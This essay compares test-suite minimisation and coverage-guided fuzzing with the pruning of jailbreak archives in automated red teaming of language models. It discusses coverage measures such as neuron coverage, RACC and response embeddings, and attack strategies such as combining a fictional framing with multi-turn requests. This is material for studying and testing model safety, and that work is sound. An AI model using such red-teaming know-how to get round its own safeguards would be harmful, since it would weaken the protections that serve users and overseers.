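Developers rerun a program's tests whenever they change the program, and the set of tests grows with it. Well before AFL existed, researchers were asking what a smaller set would miss. Their experiments are simpler to interpret than the fuzzing trials because nobody mutates the tests afterwards, so a fault stays hidden if no test in the reduced set exposes it.

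In the 1990s, Wong, Horgan and colleagues studied how shrinking a test set without changing its coverage affects fault detection, in *Effect of Test Set Minimization on Fault Detection Effectiveness*. Yoo and Harman describe the experiment in their survey, *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*. It used ten common Unix programs with artificial faults. In the suites with the highest coverage, reduction removed 44% of the tests and lost only 1.45% of the faults that the full suites had detected.

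Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues (2002) concluded the opposite, that reduction can leave fault detection "severely compromised". On the Siemens programs, a standard collection, more than half of 1,000 reduced suites missed over 50% of the faults the original suites had detected, and some missed all of them.

A reduced test set can keep the same coverage but miss faults that the full set revealed, because a fault may depend on the values in a run as well as the path it takes through the code. Suppose a line of code divides 100 by x − 7. Every test that reaches the line covers it, but only a test with x = 7 makes the program fail. A reduction tool needs to keep just one test that covers the line, so it may drop the one with x = 7.

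The two teams' experiments differed in how rare the faults were. Wong and colleagues called a fault hard to detect if fewer than a quarter of the tests exposed it. Only 41% of their faults were that hard to detect, compared with all of the faults Rothermel and colleagues used. A small random selection of tests will usually expose a common fault but miss a rare one. Reduction tools that select tests by coverage have the same problem whenever coverage doesn't distinguish the tests that expose a fault from those that don't.

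Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Wong and colleagues lost only 0.39% of detection even on their hardest faults. The makeup of their suites also made large losses less likely. Many had low coverage and few redundant tests, so reduction removed less than 20% of their tests, and some contained a few strong tests that caught most of the faults. Rothermel and colleagues built their suites with varying numbers of redundant tests, and reduction cut them heavily.

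Both teams later tested *space*, a larger program from the European Space Agency, and got similar results. The average loss was below 7.3% for Wong and colleagues and 8.9% for Rothermel and colleagues. Random reduction to the same size lost 18.1%, so coverage does carry information about faults. This suggests that the teams' earlier results conflicted because they had chosen different programs, tests and faults. For rare failures, the results of Rothermel and colleagues are the better guide, since all the faults they used were hard to detect.

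McMaster and Memon, whose work Yoo and Harman also describe, found a way to estimate the loss for a particular fault. For each item that the tests must cover, such as a line of code, they calculate

(tests that reach the item and expose the fault) ÷ (tests that reach the item).

They take the highest of these shares as the chance that a reduced suite still exposes the fault. If 100 tests reach a line, only one of them exposes the fault and no other covered item has a higher share, the chance is 1%, the same as the chance of keeping the one working attack in a family of 100. McMaster and Memon also found that the kind of coverage that best preserves fault detection differs from fault to fault. Jeffrey and Gupta had earlier combined two kinds of coverage, keeping a test that was redundant by one if it added something by the other. Their suites were larger than those reduced by one measure,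 but preserved fault detection better. A red-teaming filter could likewise drop an attack only if it resembles an earlier one in both wording and technique.

### From seeds to attacks

The case for distillation rests on limited time, which is also a constraint in red teaming. Like AFL with its 120,000 images, an attacker model with an archive of 100,000 prompts and a limit of 5,000 rewrites will never reach most of its archive. If most of the prompts are versions of one trick, most of the rewrites will be too. The FreeType result suggests there is less reason to prune an archive of a few hundred prompts.

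Distillation chooses starting points for mutation, whereas red-teaming attacks are often finished tests. A fuzzer may run millions of mutated inputs in a single trial, so it has many chances to rebuild something like seed C from A and B. When a filter drops a red-teaming attack before the target sees it, the tester can find the failure it would have exposed only if the attacker happens to write something close enough again, and the filter may then reject the new version for the same reason.

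Distillation tools also run every seed to measure its coverage before discarding any, so they can catch a file that crashes the program by itself. To do the same, a red-teaming tester would have to send every attack to the target once and prune only the list of attacks to develop further. That would lose most of the savings from pruning, and one answer from a language model is weaker evidence of whether an input causes a failure than one run of an ordinary program.

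One recent fuzzing tool, *FuzzWise* (Dhulipala, Rong and colleagues, 2025), does discard inputs without running them. One language model writes test inputs and another predicts which lines of code each input would reach. If the prediction shows no new coverage, the tool discards the input and generates another. Compared with existing methods, it produced 42% fewer tests and about 11% more coverage. For one short Java program, an older tool generated 65 tests and distilled them to 46, none of which exposed a known error, while three tests from FuzzWise did. The predictions work because the predicting model has the program's source code, which determines the lines each input will reach. A red-teaming filter that has only the attack prompts lacks comparable information, so its predictions about which attacks are redundant are likely to be worse.

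Distillation is also easy to undo, because it makes a smaller copy of the corpus and leaves the original on disk. A tester can distil the original again with a different coverage measure or, as some fuzzing teams do, draw a new random subset for each run. The libxml2 bug that 240 trials missed could still be found because the researchers had kept all 79,032 files. A red-teaming system can keep the same option by storing the attacks it prunes.

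## Keeping only inputs that reach new code: what fuzzers discard during a run

Corpus distillation happens once, before fuzzing starts, and leaves the original collection on disk. During the run, the fuzzer generates millions of new inputs and permanently discards nearly all of them.

In the pseudocode in *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), the fuzzer checks after each run whether the program crashed. If it did, the fuzzer saves the input in a separate set of crashes. Otherwise, it adds the input to the corpus only if the run was "interesting", which usually means that it reached new code.

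The fuzzer checks for a crash before applying this rule, so the rule can't hide a crash that has already happened. It can only remove inputs that the fuzzer might later have mutated into crashing ones. A red-teaming filter that drops attacks before running them on the target can also remove attacks that would themselves have caused a failure.

### Rewarding distance from earlier behaviour

Novelty search keeps whatever is new, even if it doesn't look like progress. Lehman and Stanley introduced it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) for problems where the obvious measure of progress is misleading. They used repeated mutation and selection to develop small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious measure there is how close the robot finishes to the goal. Rewarding that can trap the search in a dead end right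 beside the goal when the correct route first leads away from it.

Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a robot for behaving differently from the others. The novelty of robot x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar robots from the current population and an archive of earlier ones. The researcher chooses k and the distance measure, dist, which compares the robots' behavior rather than the structure of their networks.

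Suppose dist is the distance between the places where two robots stop, and k is 3. A robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 metres from its three nearest neighbours scores the average, 3. One that stops 10 centimetres from each of them scores 0.1. The search breeds from the highest-scoring robots, and any robot that scores above a fixed threshold enters the archive permanently. At first, a robot can score well just by running into a different wall. Once the archive contains all the easy collisions, only robots that get further into the maze score well.

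Novelty search solved the maze in significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In harder mazes, novelty search nearly always succeeded, while the other search almost always failed.

Lehman and Stanley explain that novelty search doesn't wander forever because many different networks bring the robot to the same place, so there are far fewer behaviours than networks. The search also loses information this way, because two robots that stop at the same place by different routes have a distance of zero between them, even if a small change to one route would lead to the goal. Lehman and Stanley recommend novelty search mainly for problems where the goal is misleading, behaviour is easy to describe and the setting limits what can happen.

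### The yes-or-no version in AFL

Coverage-guided fuzzers apply the same idea to code. *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* (Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, 2022) describes how one of them, AFL, does this. AFL keeps a map of about 65,000 one-byte counters and increments one each time a run follows an edge between two blocks of code. After the run, it sorts the counts into eight ranges. AFL saves the input if the run used a counter that no earlier run had used, or if a counter's count fell in a range new for that counter.

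This rule gives only a yes or a no, so an input with one new edge counts as much as one with a thousand. AFL also compares each input with the combined record of all earlier runs, whereas Lehman and Stanley's formula compares it with its nearest neighbours. The two methods can therefore give different results for an input that combines features of earlier ones.

In the distillation example, seed C (edges 2 and 3) combined an edge from A (1 and 2) with one from B (3 and 4). Let the distance between two seeds be the share of their combined edges that they don't have in common. C has one of three edges in common with each of A and B, so its distance from each is two thirds. With k = 2, its novelty score is also two thirds, which is fairly high on a scale from 0 to 1. But if AFL has already run A and B, it has recorded all four edges, so it discards C for adding no new ones.

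### Testing the rule against alternatives

Fioraldi and colleagues compared AFL's rule with one that saves an input only if it raises a single score. The score, which they adapted from the fuzzer VUzzer, rises with how many code blocks a run executes and how often it executes them. They also tested a version of AFL that used both rules.

Each version ran on 25 programs with known bugs, for 20 trials of 23 hours per program. The table gives each version's average score for bugs found, where 100 would mean the best result on every program.

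| Rule for saving inputs | Average result |
|---|---|
| New coverage | 83.32 |
| Both rules | 83.08 |
| Higher score only | 70.17 |

As in the maze, a search that kept varied inputs did better overall than one that pursued a single measure of progress. But the score-only version did best on four of the 25 programs, each by a statistically significant margin. On the interpreter for the PHP language, it found the most bugs while reaching hardly any new code. The researchers suggest that these bugs are in code that the first inputs already reach, behind conditions that take many tries to satisfy. The other versions spent that time exploring new code.

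The comparison supports selecting inputs for novelty rather than by a single score, but it doesn't show that AFL is right to discard inputs that add no new coverage, because none of the three versions kept a broad sample of them.

A second experiment is more relevant to pruning. Fioraldi and colleagues switched off the counts, so that AFL saved an input only if it reached a new edge. This version discards more inputs, such as those that only repeat a loop more often. It scored 88.09 for bugs found, compared with 74.36 for normal AFL. They suggest that the counts fill the corpus with inputs that are too similar, so AFL spends its time mutating those instead of exploring new code.

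The advantage was uneven, though. The stricter version did better on five programs, four of them by a statistically significant margin, while normal AFL did better on six, two of them significantly. On a separate set of 22 programs, normal AFL scored slightly higher for code reached, at 99.63 to 97.99. The researchers therefore advise testers who run several fuzzers in parallel to include one without the counts.

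### Input shadowing and restarts

In *Novelty Not Found* (2025), Schiller and colleagues studied what fuzzers discard under rules like AFL's. They call it input shadowing when the fuzzer drops a useful input because earlier inputs have already covered the same code.

Suppose a program crashes only if a certain number in a file is exactly 50,000. In the first input to reach the relevant code, that number is 10, and the fuzzer saves the input. A later input has 49,990 but takes the same path, so the fuzzer discards it. AFL's standard mutations include adding each whole number from 1 to 35, and adding 10 to the number in the discarded input would have caused the crash.

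The fuzzer would have kept the second input if it had come first, so what a run discards depends partly on chance. Schiller and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same program cover overlapping code but differ in how often they execute each block, so two runs with similar coverage may have tested a particular block to very different degrees. In an earlier report on the project, also called *Novelty Not Found*, the researchers traced the problem to the assumption that new coverage is a good guide to which inputs are interesting.

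Their remedy is to restart the fuzzer from time to time so that different inputs can come first. Across 15 programs, restarts raised average coverage. The fuzzer also found more bugs and triggered them more reliably. Reliability matters for rare failures because a tester who runs the fuzzer only once will probably miss a bug that turns up in one run out of 30.

The rise in coverage after restarts suggests that some shadowed inputs were steps towards new code, even though they added no coverage themselves. But a restart replaces the whole corpus, including any build-up of similar seeds, so shadowing may not explain the entire gain.

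Several short runs can do better than one long run. Suppose the order in which inputs arrive makes a bug reachable in only 30% of runs, and running the others longer doesn't help. One run then has at most a 30% chance of finding the bug, however long it lasts. Ten independent runs have up to a 97% chance, if each is long enough to find the bug when it is reachable. However, every run must first cover the easy code again.

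In the doctoral dissertation *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing*, Schiller argues that small practical changes such as restarts can outperform increasingly complex algorithms. Schiller also tested versions of AFL++ from the past six years and found no consistent improvement, even though its developers had added techniques from academic research.

### A bug that needs two functions together

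In March 2026, Google Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, published an example of a useful input that a coverage rule discards. The team was fuzzing libxslt, a program that transforms XML documents according to instructions in a file called a stylesheet. Its fuzzer, Jackalope, can follow a grammar when it mutates stylesheets so that they keep a valid structure.

The bug appears only if a stylesheet passes the result of one function, document(), to another, generate-id(). There are other conditions, but this one is enough to show the problem. The table shows four samples that the fuzzer might generate, in order.

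| Sample | New coverage? | What the fuzzer does |
|---|---|---|
| Calls document() | Yes | Saves it |
| Calls generate-id() on unrelated data | Yes | Saves it |
| Calls both functions, on separate data | No | Discards it |
| Passes the result of document() to generate-id() | No | Saves it only if the program crashes |

The first two samples together cover all the code that the bug needs. The third is closer to the bug because it contains both calls, and the fuzzer only has to connect them. But it reaches no new code, so the fuzzer discards it and goes back to samples that contain one call each. The fourth sample connects the calls correctly, but if it doesn't meet one of the other conditions, the fuzzer discards it too.

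With only two functions, the fuzzer will eventually find the bug by combining samples at random. Project Zero warns that the search takes more and more computation when a bug needs a chain of three or more functions. Suppose a chain has two connections, and each takes 1,000 tries on average. A fuzzer that saved the first connection before working on the second would need about 2,000 tries, while one that had to make both in the same mutation would need about a million.

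A finer measure of coverage that records how data moves between functions could solve this problem, because passing the result of document() to generate-id() would then count as new. The Project Zero researcher knew of no practical tool that does this. A fuzzer that generates every stylesheet from scratch, without using coverage, might find this bug just as easily, although coverage helps in many other cases.

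### A corpus full of near-duplicates

Project Zero found little variety in the corpus left by keeping only inputs that reach new code, even though this rule discards so many inputs. Samples 603 and 1,128 from one of its sessions came from different points in the run, but long stretches of them were identical.

A fuzzer can save samples that are nearly identical as texts, because a mutation usually changes only a small part of a sample. If the change reaches code that no earlier sample reached, the fuzzer saves the whole sample, including the unchanged parts. It may then mutate the new sample and save another close variant.

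Jackalope can also write samples from scratch, but these rarely reach new code late in a session, so small edits dominate. It can also trim each sample towards the part that reached the new code, but it stops at a set size because Project Zero found that keeping some of the surrounding material works better.

Project Zero's solution is a type of restart that preserves earlier results:

1. A worker, which is one running copy of the fuzzer, starts with an empty corpus and runs for a period T.
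2. The worker exchanges samples with a central server, so that each receives the samples that add to its coverage.
3. The worker runs for another period T with the combined corpus, uploads anything new and shuts down.
4. A new worker starts with an empty corpus.

Half of the fuzzing time therefore goes to searches that earlier samples can't influence, and in the other half the fuzzer can combine new samples with old ones. With many machines, the team gets a similar effect by letting each machine build its own corpus for a while before the machines exchange samples.

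Project Zero tested this on an older version of libxslt, in four week-long sessions on a single machine. Two sessions used one uninterrupted worker and found five and two unique crashes. The other two used restarts, with T set to an hour in one and ten minutes in the other. The sessions with restarts found more unique crashes than either uninterrupted session, and found them sooner. The one-hour setting worked best.

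This is weak evidence by itself. If restarts had no effect and no sessions tied, the two sessions with restarts would still take the top two places one time in six. The uninterrupted sessions also differed widely from each other under the same settings, and Project Zero notes that the number of unique crashes is not the number of bugs. But the result agrees with the larger study by Schiller and colleagues, and it fits Herrera and colleagues' finding that a few bugs were much easier to reach from a nearly empty corpus.

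### Attacks that combine known tactics

Something similar may happen in red teaming. An attack might work only because it combines two tactics, such as a fictional setting and a request spread over several turns. If the archive already holds an attack that uses each tactic alone, a filter may treat the combination as redundant. This is a hypothesis, because the fuzzing experiments tested ordinary programs, not language models.

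The risk depends on how the filter compares attacks. A filter that keeps an attack only if it uses a tactic missing from the archive works like AFL's rule, so it would drop every combination of known tactics. A filter that compares an attack with its nearest neighbours would keep some combinations and drop others.

Suppose such a filter turns each attack into a list of numbers, and the list for the combined attack points exactly halfway between those for the two originals. If the originals have a cosine similarity of c, the combination's similarity to each of them is

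√((1 + c)/2).

When c is 0.5, the similarity is 0.87, so a filter that drops anything above 0.8 would keep both originals and drop the combination. When c is 0, the similarity is only 0.71, and the filter would keep the combination too. Real similarity measures may not place a combined attack exactly halfway between the originals, so a tester would need to check how a particular filter treats combinations.

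The same problem can affect how testers count successes. Timm and colleagues use a formula that discounts overlapping attacks. Under this formula, two equally weighted attacks that each use a single, different technique count as 2. A third attack that uses both techniques overlaps by half with each of the others. Adding it with the same weight lowers the total to 1.8, even if it works on requests where the other two fail.

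Restarting with an empty archive could recover some of these combinations, but the attacker would have to use costly queries to rediscover the easy attacks.

A tester can measure the loss with less work by sending the target a random sample of the combined attacks that the filter rejected, then calculating the share that expose failures neither original attack exposes. Each original should get as many responses as the combination and one original would get together, so that extra sampling doesn't explain the difference.

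## What can take the place of code coverage in a language model

A fuzzer distinguishes two inputs by the branches they take through a program, but a language model has almost no branches. The software turns every prompt, whether a recipe request or an attack, into numbers and multiplies them by the same weights, layer after layer, so nearly every prompt covers the same code. Some newer models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, but a prompt has many tokens, which together probably use most of the sub-networks. *TensorFuzz* (2018), which describes an early tool for fuzzing neural networks, concluded that coverage methods for ordinary programs don't transfer straightforwardly to neural networks.

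Sampling adds another difficulty. When a model answers the same prompt in different words, its internal activity differs too.

Failure is also harder to identify in a language model than in a program, because it depends on a judgement of the answer rather than a crash. A bug in a program sits at a particular place in the code, so a test that never reaches that place can't trigger it. But an unsafe answer may not activate any part of the network that safe answers leave inactive.

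Researchers have tried to replace edge coverage by comparing attacks' words, their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the texts), their places in a table of attack types, the activity they cause inside the target, or the target's responses. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) names three properties that any coverage measure should have. Adding a test should never lower the score, the order of the tests shouldn't matter, and the score should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop. Edge coverage has all three properties, but several of the substitutes lack at least one.

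### Do attacks that look alike fail together?

For pruning, two attacks that a measure treats as the same also need to succeed or fail together, because the tester will use the result of one to stand for both. A tester can check this by sending both attacks to the target for pairs that the measure would merge.

Simple agreement is a poor way to score the results when failures are rare. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 such pairs, in which the filter would keep the first attack and drop the second. The first attack works in 10 pairs, the second works in 10, and both work in only 2. The outcomes agree in 98.4% of pairs because almost none of the attacks work. But the filter would hide 80% of the failures that the dropped attacks expose, because the kept attack works in only 2 of those 10 pairs.

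The tester should compare that figure with the one for attacks paired at random, which would be about 99% here. The measure in this example carries some information about which attacks work, but far too little to prune by. Sorting the pairs into similarity bands, such as 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9, would show whether a stricter threshold solves the problem.

Testers also need to sample several responses to each attack. If an attack works 10% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will have different outcomes 18% of the time, and a tester who samples only one response per attack could mistake this randomness for a difference between attacks. The results apply only to the model tested, because a rewording that changes one model's answer may not change another's.

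The coverage studies described below compare whole sets of prompts, not pairs, so they don't answer this question directly. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* comes closer with an experiment on paraphrased personality texts, though these texts weren't attacks. One paraphrase raised the attack's success rate from 6% to 32%, so the outcome must have differed on at least 26% of the requests. Some of that difference may be due to chance.

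### Shared words and cosine similarity

BLEU, which researchers at IBM developed in 2002 to score machine translations, measures how many short runs of words one text shares with another. For a text of c words and a reference text of r words, it is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of the text's single words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word runs that do, and so on up to four words. A repeated run counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. B, a penalty for short texts, equals 1 if the text is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter.

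Self-BLEU scores each attack in a set for its overlap with all the others, then averages the scores. A high average means the set is repetitive. Larger sets offer more chances of a match, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size.

Cosine similarity works on lists of numbers. For two lists a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the simplest version, each entry counts how often a particular word occurs.

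Take the sentence "The museum is open to visitors on Monday mornings." The table compares it with two others.

| Second sentence | Meaning | BLEU | Cosine of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is closed to visitors on Monday mornings. | Reversed | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| On Monday mornings, people can visit the museum. | Nearly the same | 0 | 0.59 |

The sentence with the opposite meaning is the closer match by both measures. The paraphrase gets a BLEU of 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the original. The problem is worse in longer texts, since changing one word in the middle of a 30-word text leaves a BLEU of about 0.91.

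A filter based on BLEU would merge attacks that put different requests into the same long template, even if the target refuses one request and answers the other. It would also keep paraphrases and translations of a single attack as separate entries.

Most filters that use cosine similarity get their lists of numbers from an embedding model, a neural network trained to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. These filters are better at recognising paraphrases. But "open" and "closed" occur in much the same contexts, so an embedding model may still place the two museum sentences close together. The filter may also treat attacks on the same subject as duplicates when they use different tactics. It cannot take account of where the attacker plants the text, which decided the outcome in *GitInject*.

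A similarity threshold also makes the result depend on the order in which attacks arrive. Suppose the lists for attacks A and C each have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the list for B, but only 0.5 with each other. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter keeps both A and C if A arrives first, but keeps only B if B arrives first.

### A grid of risks and attack styles

A tester can avoid measuring distance by sorting attacks into a grid. The rows might be ten kinds of harm and the columns five styles of attack, such as role play or a request spread over several turns. Coverage is the share of the 50 boxes that the tests have reached. This score never falls as tests are added, doesn't depend on their order and has a maximum of 100%.

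The grid puts all attacks with the same two labels in one box, however different they are. Paraphrases of a request all share a box, so a tester who kept one attack per box would lose the extra failures that Zhou, Yao and colleagues found by putting requests in five forms. Finer boxes reduce the loss, but their number grows quickly. Adding ten languages to this grid, for example, would make 500 boxes. The grid also has no box for a kind of failure that nobody listed.

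Wei, Chen and colleagues built coverage of six threat categories into their search of GPT-OSS-20B. Their score is

C = (number of categories in which at least one attack scores above the detection threshold) / 6.

They required a coverage score of at least 0.8, which means at least five of the six categories. When they removed this requirement but kept the one for diversity, the search found 44 vulnerabilities instead of 47, and all 44 fell into two categories. With a weaker requirement of 0.5, it found 46 in four categories. In this one set of small counts, the coverage requirement had little effect on the number of failures found but a large effect on the number of categories they fell into.

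Unlike code coverage, the category score counts a category only after an attack has succeeded in it. A score of four out of six may mean that the target resists attacks in the other two categories or that the search has hardly tried them. Further failures in the same category don't raise the score, so a search that finds six vulnerabilities can reach the same maximum score as one that finds 47.

### Early tests of neuron coverage

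Some substitutes look inside the target. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which counts how many neurons respond strongly to at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one input) / (all neurons).

The tester chooses the threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, where coverage is 67% when t is 0 and 17% when t is 0.75.

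*DeepXplore* argued for neuron coverage by comparing it with line coverage of the Python code that trains and tests a network. Unlike line coverage, neuron coverage varied with both the inputs and the network. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7% of the neurons in one network and 83.6% in another. The comparison shows that neuron coverage can distinguish between sets of tests, but not that a set with higher coverage finds more faults.

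In 2019, two papers questioned that link. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, by Li and colleagues, argued that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial examples (inputs altered to make the network err) rather than from high coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* reached a similarly sceptical conclusion.

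Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link by deliberately increasing coverage. They took two established methods for altering images to cause errors in a network, and added a term that rewards activity spread across many neurons. Using eight networks, they generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the altered images' success at causing errors, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative, which they describe as a lack of correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They don't call coverage useless, but they warn against making it the goal of a search.

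Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that Yan and colleagues found fewer defects with a search guided by coverage than with one that used the network's gradients, which indicate how each small change to an input would affect the output.

### Neuron coverage under jailbreak attacks

These studies used images, and the networks were far smaller than a modern language model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested five kinds of neuron coverage with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The four models they tested, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-27B-it, are now old. They began with 1,500 ordinary questions and measured how much coverage rose when they added 500 more prompts. In the attention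 layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, paraphrases of ordinary questions raised basic neuron coverage by 3.2% on average, while jailbreaks raised it by 15.2%.

That gap doesn't show that coverage detects failures, because jailbreak prompts are unusual texts whether or not they work. Two of the four models had no safety training for an attack to defeat, and their coverage rose too. It rose 24% for one of them, Pythia-12B, compared with 19% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. A classifier trained on the number of active neurons in each layer distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with about 94% accuracy. That could help a developer block attacks, but a red-teaming system's prompts are all attacks, and the system has to select which ones to keep.

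A smaller experiment came closer to answering that. The researchers started with five jailbreak prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat and had GPT-4 write ten new versions of each. They rewrote the version that added the most coverage, and repeated this for five rounds. By the fifth round, this search had 32 successes, compared with 12 for a search that chose versions at random. Higher coverage went with more failures here, but the test used one target and five starting prompts. The researchers also counted successes without checking how many were distinct, and didn't compare their search with one that rewrote whichever version had worked best.

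Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, separated the effect of errors from the effect of new text more carefully. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and used typos or changed words to make two copies of each, one that the model misclassified and one that left its answer unchanged. Both sets raised coverage, but the misclassified copies raised it only about 0.3 percentage points more. Most of the rise therefore came from adding new texts, whether or not they caused errors.

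The gap was wider in one setting relevant to chatbots. In decoder-only models, which write text one token at a time, errors raised neuron coverage by 4.1 points at the strictest threshold, while harmless changes raised it by 1.9. Across all settings, however, using coverage to guide the creation of new tests increased the number of errors by less than 5%. Coverage was better at measuring variety. It correctly reflected how widely a set of texts was spread in 26 of 33 settings, and how evenly the set covered different categories in 30. The errors in this study were mostly wrong classifications, and the largest model was Llama-2, so the results may not hold for unsafe answers from current models.

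Newer coverage formulas also have faults. Neural Coverage, a leading one from 2023, measures how widely the activations in each layer vary and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues point out that adding tests can lower this score, even though the larger set includes everything in the smaller one. If two tests give one neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The formula's designers tried to fix this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering the tests lowered the score by as much as 10.42%.

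They also reject the assumption that a test set that exposes more failures should have higher coverage. A set of only unusual cases may expose many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. So an attack can be worth keeping when pruning even if it adds no coverage.

### Safety directions and features

Most of a model's neurons have little to do with safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure coverage only along directions that matter for harmful requests. They run 100 harmful prompts through the target and record the activations in its middle layers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the 64 directions in which those activations vary most. A new prompt x gets a score on each direction vⱼ:

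fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

where h(x) is its list of activations and μ is the average for the 100 prompts. In the simplest version, coverage is the share of directions on which at least one prompt scores above a threshold. The full measure averages six versions, some of which look at combinations of directions.

The researchers compared it with the average of five kinds of neuron coverage on three open models with about 7 billion parameters. They started with a set of harmful requests from one of two collections, SorryBench or ORBench, and added the same number of prompts of various kinds. The table shows the average rise in coverage.

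| Prompts added | Neuron coverage, SorryBench | Neuron coverage, ORBench | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other harmful requests | 8.8% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Rewordings | 7.8% | 21.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 21.6% | 43.3% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Harmless prompts raised neuron coverage more than successful jailbreaks did, so a search that tried to increase neuron coverage could drift away from attacks. RACC avoids this problem, but it distinguishes less clearly between successful jailbreaks and other harmful requests. On SorryBench, both kinds of prompt raised its score for Vicuna-7B by almost exactly the same amount.

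In another test, the pool contained only attempted attacks, 70% of which had failed. The researchers sorted the attacks into batches and picked the batches that added the most coverage. By the time they had picked half the batches, they had selected between 110 and 115 successful attacks on average using RACC's three combined scores, compared with 89 using neuron coverage, and had reached about 38 categories of harm instead of 33. This is better evidence than a test of telling attacks from ordinary prompts, because here higher coverage went with more successes among the attacks. But the advantage was uneven. On Llama-2, one version of RACC led to 74 successes, compared with 72 for neuron coverage.

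RACC is a risky guide for pruning near-duplicates, because its designers assumed that rewordings are redundant. They saw it as a strength that rewordings barely raise the score, but they didn't test whether the reworded prompts succeed on the same requests as the originals. A rewording that works where the original fails may therefore add little to the score. Zhou, Li and colleagues made a similar assumption. They checked that paraphrases drew similar answers, but only for harmless questions, such as what the capital of France is.

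The measure also depends on the harms in its 100 starting prompts. When Wei, Zhang and colleagues tested it on categories of harm missing from those prompts, its score was 25% lower than for categories the prompts included. The researchers present this drop as evidence that the measure tracks the intended concepts. But the drop is a weakness for finding rare failures, because an attack that exposes an unexpected kind of harm may appear to add nothing.

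One of RACC's six versions could help with attacks that combine known tactics, which AFL's rule for new edges tends to discard. It counts pairs of directions that are active in the same prompt (64 directions make 2,016 pairs), so an attack can add coverage by activating two familiar directions together for the first time. On Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the starting prompts already covered almost every pair, so new attacks could add almost nothing. A higher threshold for counting a direction as active might leave more pairs for new attacks to cover.

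Another approach breaks activations down into countable features. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that represents each activation pattern as a few active features from a large set. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies this to test questions for language models and treats a collection as redundant if many of its questions activate the same features. Counting features resembles edge coverage more closely than comparing embeddings does, because each feature is either active or not. *Less is Enough* (2026) proves that such a count gives the exact coverage of the features, while groups of ordinary embeddings only approximate it. The proof defines coverage in terms of those features, so it doesn't show whether two attacks that activate the same features also fail together.

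All these measures need access to the target's activations, which outside testers don't have for closed models. A developer can get them with little compute. Zhou, Li and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the prompt separated attacks from paraphrases best, and that the difference generally shrank as the model generated more tokens. A filter could therefore run the prompt through the model once, then decide whether to generate a full response.

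### Comparing the target's responses

Novelty search compares behaviour, and the closest match in a language model is the target's responses. A tester can turn each response into an embedding and merge attacks whose responses are similar. Unrelated prompts would then count as the same attack if they drew the same unsafe answer, and near-identical prompts would stay separate if one drew a refusal and the other an answer.

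This avoids the main danger of comparing prompts, because the tester has already seen whether each attack works. The measure is least informative about attacks that fail. Refusals are so alike that it may put thousands of failed attacks in one group and keep a single example. Some of those attacks may be one edit away from working, and others may work once in 50 tries. A measure fine enough to separate out a refusal that revealed a small detail would keep more of them, but it would also separate two refusals of the same prompt because of random differences in wording.

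A model's activations can sometimes indicate what type of response it will give. Zhou, Li and colleagues grouped 800 prompts by their activations in Llama-2-7B-Chat. A quarter were harmful requests that the model was expected to refuse, and another quarter were similar requests with a string of text added to make the model comply. These two kinds of prompt fell into the same group in an early layer but had separated by the last layer. A filter that used the early layer could therefore have dropped an attack as a duplicate of a request that the model refuses. The added strings may explain part of the separation, so a stronger test would compare successful and unsuccessful attacks of the same type.

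Comparing the model's actual responses is more reliable, but it requires querying the model first, so it doesn't reduce the number of queries. It is better suited to choosing which attacks to develop further or to grouping findings for review.

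## Archives that keep one attack per category

A grid of risks and attack styles can guide a search as well as measure its coverage. MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, stores the best solution it finds for each cell of a grid. Several red-teaming systems build on it. Attacks compete only with others in the same cell, so one successful trick is less likely to crowd out the rest. But if each cell holds only one attack, the system discards every other attack that belongs there.

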